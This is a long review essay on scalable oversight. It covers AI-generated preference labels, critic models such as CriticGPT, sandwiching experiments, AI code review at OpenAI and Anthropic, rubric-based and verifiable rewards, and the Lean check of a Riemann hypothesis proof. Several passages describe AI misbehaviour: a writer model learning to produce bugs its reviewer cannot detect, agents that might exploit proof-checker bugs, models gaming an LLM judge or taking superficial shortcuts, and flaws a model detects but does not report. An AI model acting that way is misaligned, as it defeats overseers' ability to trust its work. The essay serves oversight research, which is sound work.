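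An AI labeller can be more accurate than human raters yet score lower on agreement with them than one that copies their mistakes. Suppose human raters pick the better answer in 70% of a set of hard comparisons. One AI labeller picks the better answer 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. It agrees with them when both are right, which happens in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases, and when both are wrong, which happens in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so its measured agreement is 66%. Another labeller copies the raters exactly, errors included, and gets 100%. A developer who trusted the agreement rate would choose the second labeller, even though it picks the better answer only 70% of the time.

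Win rates have the same weakness, because raters don't penalize errors they cannot see. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training raised people's approval of answers much faster than it raised correctness. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) links the growing interest in AI preferences to the difficulty of judging superhuman work, but neither of these studies includes any such work. Testing AI labels on work the raters cannot judge would require something like sandwiching.

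In Google's harmlessness result, AI labels produced a better model than human labels did, but people recognised the replies as harmless, so they could still evaluate the task themselves. The AI labels may have worked better because the human labels were inconsistent, while one model following a fixed instruction gave a cleaner signal.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. Noise is easier to fix. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time, and adding more raters improves it further. But if a model consistently misjudges some type of answer, asking it again repeats the mistake.

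Human labels can be biased too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and the people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. AI judges noticed nearly all the swaps when they could see their own earlier reasoning, but missed more than half when they couldn't. For judgments like these, low agreement between human and AI labels may be due as much to the human labels as to the AI.

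### Comparisons with experts

Researchers have more recently started comparing AI labels with those of specialists, and the measured agreement can depend heavily on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) uses summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the AI did, and a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The crowd's ratings depended mainly on which article a summary came from, while the experts distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries.

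*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar result for two other judges, which agreed with experts much more than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance. Neither the judges nor the crowdworkers agreed with the experts on fluency. For most aspects of a summary, then, a developer who wants to predict experts' judgments would do better using a model than crowdworkers. This goes further than the Google study, but it still relies on experts who can judge the work.

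The same pattern appears in judgments about research. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, which had a correlation of 0.57 with one another. Weaker models had lower correlations with the experts, down to 0.43. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on for both experts and models, and the only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had a GPT-5.5 judge compare pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time, but the comparison covered only ten pairs. When experts agree this little, matching them is a low standard, because their ratings cannot establish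 which idea would work.

AI labels seem to do less well when the judge has to assess a long piece of work as a whole. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers agents that plan a series of experiments. Two experts' assessments of complete planning records had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.54 with the AI judge's. The margins of error overlap, so the gap might be due to chance. If the gap is real, it matters because records of this kind are the ones people have the least time to read.

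Results from the professions are mixed. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two AI judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters on replies offering emotional support, including on whether a reply endorsed the user's view, where the clinicians often disagreed with each other. Most of the AI judges in *PRBench* (2025) agreed with experts on grades for professional work about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, but experts had already written the grading criteria. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), however, a model's grading of a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from that of human examiners. Models tested on the exam scored below 40% on legal reasoning. Lee and colleagues had advised developers to keep trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

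For questions with a right answer, the quality of AI labels depends largely on whether the labeller could have answered the questions itself. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label answers to many kinds of question at the Chinese company Tencent. Its labels matched human checks 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where a coin toss would get 50%. After training on these labels, the company's model won more preference comparisons than before, but the share of its answers that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. Li and colleagues concluded that the answers had improved in style but become less correct. Giving ChatGPT the standard answers raised its accuracy to about 80% on both mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Satisfaction rose when the model was trained on those labels and given extra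 training on harmful prompts.

Today's models can solve most such problems, so the figures are out of date. In 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2* described models as more reliable than its human annotators on mathematics and code, because annotators are not experts in every kind of problem. On preferences with a fairly clear right answer, people working alone matched the developers' reference labels 81% of the time, and models guided by people and by similar labelled examples matched them 93% of the time. But Tencent's remedy required somebody to have the right answer already, and often nobody has it for problems at the edge of what models can do.

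Mixing AI and human labels does not always help. Lee and colleagues got no improvement from adding AI labels to human ones, and Banerjee and colleagues mostly got worse results from a mixture than from the better source alone. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had more success in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 comparisons made by members of the public, and weighted each label according to whether it improved the reward model's performance on a small set of trusted comparisons. The weighted mixture beat both human labels alone and an unweighted mixture. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead proposes using a limited number of accurate human labels to estimate and remove the bias in a large number of AI ones. Both methods help developers get more out of a few good labels, but they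 still require someone who can produce those labels.

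## Critic models that help people find errors

A model that supplies preference labels takes over the rater's job, whereas a critic model leaves the decision with a person. The critic reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it, and the person decides whether each objection holds. (In the self-critique stage of Constitutional AI, the critiques only guided the model's own revisions.)

The method depends on faults being easier to confirm than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only inside a folder called /safedir. It checks that the file's location begins with those characters, so a file in a folder called /safedir2 would also pass. A programmer can easily miss this problem but see it at once when told.

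### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the video game.

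The critics learned by imitating people. Hired labellers wrote summaries, marked which of the model's summaries had flaws, and wrote critiques of the flawed ones. Later they also judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers trained one model on all of these tasks so that it could use what it learned from writing summaries when critiquing them.

In the main experiment, labellers listed as many faults in a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Aided labellers found about 50% more faults. In model-written summaries, unaided labellers found at least one fault 54% of the time, compared with 78% for aided labellers.

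People might have accepted bad objections, so the researchers also had labellers write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a critic model's help. The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest.

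This is good evidence that critiques help people notice faults they would otherwise miss. But most of the extra faults were minor, and Saunders and colleagues say the task was not very hard for people. They also note that a critic trained by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written.

### Faults a model can detect but not explain

A critic model can't help people with a flaw that it detects but doesn't describe. To look for such flaws, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's own estimate of the chance that each answer was flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each valid critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model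 is detecting flaws that its critiques leave out.

For summaries, detection picked better answers than critique, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. Results on artificial tasks were mixed. Detection did better on a type of logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and reading questions.

One possible innocent explanation for the gap on summaries is that the model recognised the writing style of labellers whose summaries tended to be poor, without identifying any particular fault. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that larger models will automatically explain everything they detect. If a model raises no serious objection, a person can't tell whether it found no fault or failed to describe one it had detected.

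### The sandwiching experiment

Sandwiching tests whether help of this kind lets people supervise a model that is better than they are at a task. In Cotra's original example, people with no medical training would try to get medical advice from a model without consulting doctors or the medical literature. If doctors found the advice unsound, the researchers would change the method and try again. The aim is to find a method reliable enough to use where there are no experts to check the results.

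Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version with two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from school, university and professional exams and the other on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Participants could question the model however they liked. Many asked it for quotations that they could look up in the story, or restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer.

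| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

The model clearly helped people, but the researchers excluded one of the five participants from each of the two tasks because that person had done better unaided than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do in real oversight. Participants also became overconfident. On exam questions where their combined vote was as certain as the scale allowed, it was wrong 19% of the time.

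People may also have gained without judging the model's arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that some of the gain came from participants simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

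Rough arithmetic shows how much this strategy could achieve. With four choices per question, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 57% right, the same as the participants working alone. If that person instead uses the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time for the rest, the total becomes 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. That matches the actual result, on the generous assumption that the model does as well on the questions the person doesn't know as on the others. The strategy stops helping once the model correctly answers every question the person can, which is when oversight matters most.

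### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved from summaries to code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF instead of imitation. Contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, which provided the comparisons for RLHF.

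The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for when they compared critiques. When the researchers left out the programs with planted bugs, contractors agreed with each other less and the resulting critics were much worse.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same code themselves. They typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% on natural ones. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library the code used. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could surely have beaten the models, but these contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

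CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones, much more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and raised more false alarms. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

r + λn

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages that the critique objects to, and λ is a number the researchers choose. Suppose one critique has two objections and a score of 1.0, and another has four objections and a score of 0.6. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, and the shorter critique wins. If λ is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.8, and the longer one wins. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

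When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and made fewer false claims. The Decoder's *CriticGPT* reports that, according to OpenAI, people with the critic's help gave better assessments than people without it in 60% of cases. The contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments but seldom added their own. They were good at filtering out false alarms but helped little in finding bugs.

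The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. People who reviewed the answers CriticGPT flagged, with its critiques to read, found a substantial problem in 24% of them. Without a critique, second reviewers found one in 6% of the answers rated flawless. This comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques could have swayed the reviewers. The results still suggest that a critic can direct people's attention to answers worth rechecking.

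OpenAI did not test whether better reviews led to a better model, because the researchers considered it too expensive to train ChatGPT twice, once with critiques for the raters and once without. They warned that critics might make the training worse by replacing some human biases with new and more consistent ones.

### From the laboratory to code review

By late 2025 OpenAI was using a descendant of this work every day. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reviews every pull request at the company. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. They say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for deployment. CriticGPT was given only short programs, while the new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code.

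The team found that engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They therefore want each comment to have a high expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a critic model comments on a possible crash that has a 50% chance of being real. Catching a real crash would save four hours, checking the comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour through disruption and lost trust. On average, the comment saves 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 hour. A comment about a misspelt note might be right 95% of the time and still not be worth making, because reading it takes as much time as it saves.

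To reduce false alarms, OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more real bugs. The automatic checks it uses to train its coding models are instead meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if some alarms are false. OpenAI warns against using one system for both jobs. The reviewer's success with customers is therefore only indirect evidence about the checks used in training.

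As of October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Anthropic released a similar product in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of its own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. People still decide whether to approve each change.

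GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, offers AI code review through its assistant Copilot, which has done at least 60 million reviews according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. BTW Media's *GitHub's AI value is measured at the accepted pull request* cites GitHub figures showing that Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on the site by March 2026, and that over 12,000 organisations used it on every pull request. But a tool can review a change without anyone reading the review. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) introduced separate counts for people who engage with the reviews and people who only receive them.

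None of these figures measures how many bugs the tools miss. An author may change the code to satisfy the reviewer even when the comment is wrong, and an engineer who doesn't mark a finding as incorrect may not have checked it. OpenAI reports fewer bug fixes after changes go in, which is a more relevant measure, but it gives no number, and its coding models were also improving, which could explain some of the drop.

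### The optimists' best example

Code review is probably the best case for the view that oversight research pays for itself. Anthropic's reviews cost an average of $15 to $25 each, which customers pay for thoroughness, while an AI preference label costs less than a cent. This counts against critics' claim that companies took only the cheap part of the research. The link to oversight research is unusually direct, since Maja Trębacz worked on both CriticGPT and OpenAI's code reviewer. But companies might have built such tools without it, because other researchers had been applying deep learning to code review since at least 2018.

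The tools also help with code review, which people do badly. Anthropic says output per engineer tripled in a year and many pull requests got only a skim. In one case, a one-line change that looked routine would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The AI reviewer caught it, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

In most of these cases, the model is still helping with work that people can judge. The fault in the one-line change, for example, was obvious once the reviewer had pointed it out. Some cases come closer to the limit of human judgment. Trębacz (2025), in a talk that shares its title with OpenAI's post, said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether comments on other people's code were right. Several times, she had dismissed a comment on her own code and then found, after an hour's work, that the model was correct.

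Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production, but Trębacz describes code review as "scalable oversight in practice". Code review clearly fits a broad definition of the term, because a model helps people supervise more AI-written code than they could alone. It is less clear that code review would work if the code were too difficult for engineers to check the review comments, or if the model that wrote the code were trying to hide something.

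OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer may miss the same faults as the writer, and the writer could learn to produce code that the reviewer passes. To check for this, the company compares how often authors act on the reviewer's comments on model-written and human-written code. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by the model and 53% for human code, which OpenAI considers reassuringly similar. But this rate covers only faults that the reviewer noticed. If the model learned to write bugs the reviewer couldn't detect, the reviewer would make fewer comments, and authors might act on the remaining ones just as often. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in the model's code than of those in human code.

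### When people trust the assistant too much

The case for critics also depends on people continuing to use their own judgment. Recchia and colleagues tested this with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They chose subjects in which participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to a model they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

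Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong. That finding partly supports debate, where two critics argue opposite sides, although the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

People had much more time in the second study. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and half also saw GPT-4's suggestions for what to check. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%. A separate group of ten people who had no AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study.

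After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They seem to have counted each correct detail as support for its conclusion, an example of confirmation bias. The models date from 2023 and the questions had only two possible answers, so the exact results may not carry over. But people would have even better reason to trust a more accurate model, and its errors might be harder to notice.

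This bias should affect code review less when the AI reviewer objects to something, because the objection gives the engineer a reason to doubt the code. The danger is greater when the reviewer finds nothing. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of serious bugs and an engineer working independently catches 40%. If their misses are unrelated, 18% of the bugs (0.3 × 0.6) get past both. If the engineer stops looking after a clean review, 30% get through.

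*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found a similar pattern in an experiment with an earlier generation of tools. Developers who saw an automated review before writing their own found no more planted bugs than developers who worked by hand. Those who saw the review found hardly any bugs beyond the ones it listed, even though it had missed some serious ones. Today's tools catch more, so developers and tools together may well find more bugs now, but that doesn't mean people have resumed looking for what the tools miss.

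Trębacz said in 2025 that people at OpenAI were starting to rely on the reviewer as proof that code was safe, though the company's figures on missed bugs did not yet suggest a large problem. OpenAI could measure the effect of this reliance directly with the method it used for CriticGPT. It could plant bugs that the reviewer misses, show some engineers the clean review and others only the code, and count how many bugs each group finds.

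## Rubrics and automatic checks as training signals

An AI code reviewer leaves the decision to an engineer, but reinforcement learning needs an automatic score for every answer. Developers now get these scores from rubrics and verifiable rewards, as well as from reward models built from preference labels. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a single task, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) marks each answer against it. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test, a comparison with a known answer or a proof checker. Rubric scores are AI feedback, but most verifiable rewards are not, because an ordinary program does the checking.

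### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, gives the example of a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous.

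The table applies five of the seven criteria, shortened, to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 units and recommends giving all of them. Answer B recommends 150 units and explains why, but doesn't show its working.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | no | yes |
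| Shows the steps leading to 780 | 3 | yes | no |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | yes | no |

The judge gives each criterion a verdict z, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. With w for the weights, the reward in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) is

r = sum of (w × z) / sum of the positive weights

Answer A gets (5 + 3 − 1) / 17 = 0.41, and B, the safer answer, gets (5 + 4) / 17 = 0.53. Answer A could harm the patient, but it still gets more than three quarters of B's score.

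The problem arises partly because two criteria reward nearly the same thing, since anyone who shows the steps has also applied the formula. Replacing them with a single criterion worth 5 lowers A to 0.29 and raises B to 0.64. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), which builds on the Scale AI study, addresses this weakness by adding explicit steps to make model-written criteria informative, complete and free of overlap. It reports that the resulting rubrics provide high-quality training rewards.

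### What the rubrics added

Expert-written rubrics are scarce, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In the first, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the marks. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one grade from 1 to 10. With an average of 7.5 criteria per question, scoring 16 answers takes 120 verdicts with the first method and 16 with the second. The second method also produced better models overall, although a single grade makes it harder to see why an answer lost marks.

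Compared with training on a judge's grades without a rubric, the best rubric method produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a generic list of criteria used for every question.

The most informative experiment for oversight is a smaller one that varied who wrote the rubric and what the writer knew. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

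| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model can evidently replace a doctor in writing the criteria if it has a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics were still much better than no rubric, but only about as good as showing the judge the reference answer directly. The result without a reference answer matters most for overseeing AI on tasks beyond human ability, where nobody has a good answer to supply.

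GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores and also graded the medical tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The model improved much less on the multiple-choice questions, where the results hardly depend on a judge.

The weights made little difference. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes didn't change it. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to warn against, since this often takes human intuition and expertise. That would be a serious limitation for harder work, because a rubric can only penalize mistakes its writer thought of.

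### Generative reward models

A generative reward model, unlike an ordinary one, writes an assessment before it grades an answer or picks the better of two. Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to do this or train one specifically. To train one, for example, they can show it pairs of answers for which they already know the better one, let it reason about each pair, and reward it when it chooses correctly.

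Generating a written assessment takes more compute per score, but a person can read it and may notice that the judge misunderstood the question. The written reasons are not always the real ones, though. The experiments on critiques of summaries suggested that a model may detect a flaw it doesn't describe.

Gunjal and colleagues asked judge models of several sizes to score answers that medical practitioners had approved, along with altered versions of those answers. With a rubric, judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often, and the smallest judges improved the most. This looks like what scalable oversight aims for, since the rubric brought weaker judges closer to stronger ones. But a stronger model had written the rubrics with access to the reference answers, and rubrics written without those answers helped less.

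A rubric can also cover the steps that led to an answer. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that criteria for individual steps are meant to catch answers that are right for the wrong reasons. They also cite earlier work in which fixed rubrics did not capture complicated goals well.

### Training on answers that a program can check

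In the simplest verifiable reward, a program compares the model's final answer with a known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this reward is mathematically a rubric with one criterion. But for oversight, it matters a great deal whether a program or a fallible judge decides if the answer meets that criterion.

A common training algorithm is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works like this:

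1. The developer chooses a task that has a check, such as a programming problem with unit tests. These are small programs that run the model's code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.
2. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, say 16.
3. The program checks each answer and gives it a 1 or a 0.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of the 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58.
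5. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. The adjusted model then moves on to new tasks.

If all 16 answers pass, or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model sometimes solves. A rubric helps here because it can give partial credit when no answer fully succeeds.

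People still have to write the checks, or at least make sure they are right. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, requires every check to fail before the agent starts and to pass once the task is done. If the task is to rename a file, the check must fail while the file has its old name. But a check that only looks for the new name would also pass if the agent created an empty file with that name and left the original alone. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that tests whether each check captures the instruction, and repairs those that don't.

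Writing such tasks by hand is expensive, but a finished check can score any number of attempts. People specify in advance what a correct answer would be, instead of judging each answer themselves.

### A proof that no one has read

With a proof checker, people can specify the goal even when they can't follow the work. The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case so far. Alpöge's Lean proof has 17 million lines and came without a version for human readers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they confirmed it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

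Only the first of these steps required mathematical judgment, and it concerned the statement rather than the proof, so the experts would have had no more to read if the proof had been ten times as long. No one had to trust the model that wrote the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran independent checks using Claude Code, a tool from the company behind the proof, but this does little to weaken the result because anyone with enough computing power can run the same programs.

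On the day of Alpöge's release, someone else posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours. AI critics were evidently useful for finding possible faults in a long argument. But if they had found none, mathematicians would still not have known whether the proof was right.

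One of the Lean check's two weak points is the statement being proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. If Mathlib doesn't already state a theorem, an expert has to confirm that the formal version means what its author claims.

The other weak point is the checking software. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel, the small program that must approve every proof. People began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked to, but created a checker that is itself formally verified. The community used it to check the Riemann proof.

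The clearest cases of models outperforming human mathematicians are results like this, which a machine could check. One explanation is that automatic checks provide an excellent training signal. Another is that people can recognise superhuman work only where something checks it. A model might already have better strategic judgment than any person, and nobody would be able to show it.

A checker can also confirm a proof without having guided the search for it. In OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, AI agents found the solution after about 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and verifying it took another 17. Earlier training on checkable problems may have enabled the model to find the proof, but OpenAI presents Lean as the way to confirm it.

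### A substitute for oversight, or a delay

For mathematics, industry does seem to have found a substitute for the kind of oversight safety researchers were looking for. No available person could have judged the Riemann proof unaided, but we now know it is correct, and establishing this did not require debate, amplification or any other protocol in which people rely on AI judgments.

Developers can extend the same approach to some software. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a program verifier as the training signal. Unit tests try a limited number of inputs, but a verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Developers could supervise much more code this way if models keep getting better at writing such proofs and if developers can say precisely what the code should do.

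Critics can reply that this only postpones the problem until models do work that has no checker. A company choosing between two strategies can follow only one, has to wait years for the result, and even then the result may be due to luck. Research judgment is similarly hard to check, because the best project to try can still fail. In safety work, a developer can check that a model passes a test, but they want to know how it will behave when the stakes are real and it has an opportunity that no test offered.

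Formalizing these questions would not help much at present. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even though it remains unproved, but nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe. A flawless proof of the wrong statement could make people overconfident. Rubrics are more flexible, but whoever writes them still has to know what to include.

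Even if training on mathematics and code also made a model good at strategy and safety research, its developers would not know when to trust it in those fields. For this kind of work, the critics seem to be right that checkers have delayed the need for oversight. Better models may make that need more urgent, because people will want to use their advice.

### Whether the training carries over

How soon the problem becomes urgent depends partly on how far skills learned from checkable tasks extend to other work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in several ways. They varied only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward, using the same algorithm and about 5,000 prompts each time. The last two columns in the table show results from tests of open-ended conversation, in which an LLM judge compares the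 model's replies with another model's.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, answers checked by a small model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

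Training on maths problems improved the model's code about as much as the other methods did, although almost none of the problems involved programming. It also improved conversation a lot, but from a very low starting point, since the raw model had never been trained as an assistant. The chat scores then levelled off well below those of the version trained on chat requests. General-Reasoner, a 2025 model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers, didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two chat tests.

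Training carried over more strongly in the other direction. The reward model was never given a correct answer, but the version trained with it did nearly as well at maths as the one trained with an automatic check. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences. On the hardest competition problems, the automatic check gave the trained model a small advantage, but it gave none to a version twice the size.

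The study is well controlled, and a second judge ranked the methods in the same order, though it gave lower chat scores. The results suggest that automatic checks don't teach everything that makes a chat reply good. But the models are tiny by current standards, and they answered without extended reasoning. Most importantly, people can judge ordinary chat replies, so the study leaves open how well the training would carry over to strategy or research.

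Tests on larger models mostly cover work that can be checked. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. On one benchmark, whose tasks required hours of work, longer than any in training, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. In the newly solved tasks that the researchers read, the original model had forgotten requirements, tested too narrowly, broken things that worked or checked its results against poor evidence. People make the same mistakes when they plan research, so learning to avoid them could help there too, but these benchmarks don't measure research planning.

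The wider evidence is mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones. It also cites a 2025 study in which models trained on scheduling and similar optimisation problems improved through superficial shortcuts. Even in checkable fields, researchers disagree about how much new ability the training creates. In some experiments, it made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. In others, longer training extended that range on some difficult tasks but not others.

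Some researchers have tried to do without the checker. In *RLPR* (2025), the model reasons about a question, and its reward rises with the probability it then assigns to the words of a reference answer. This works for answers that can be phrased in too many ways for a simple program to compare, but somebody still has to supply the right answer.

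## Where production methods came from

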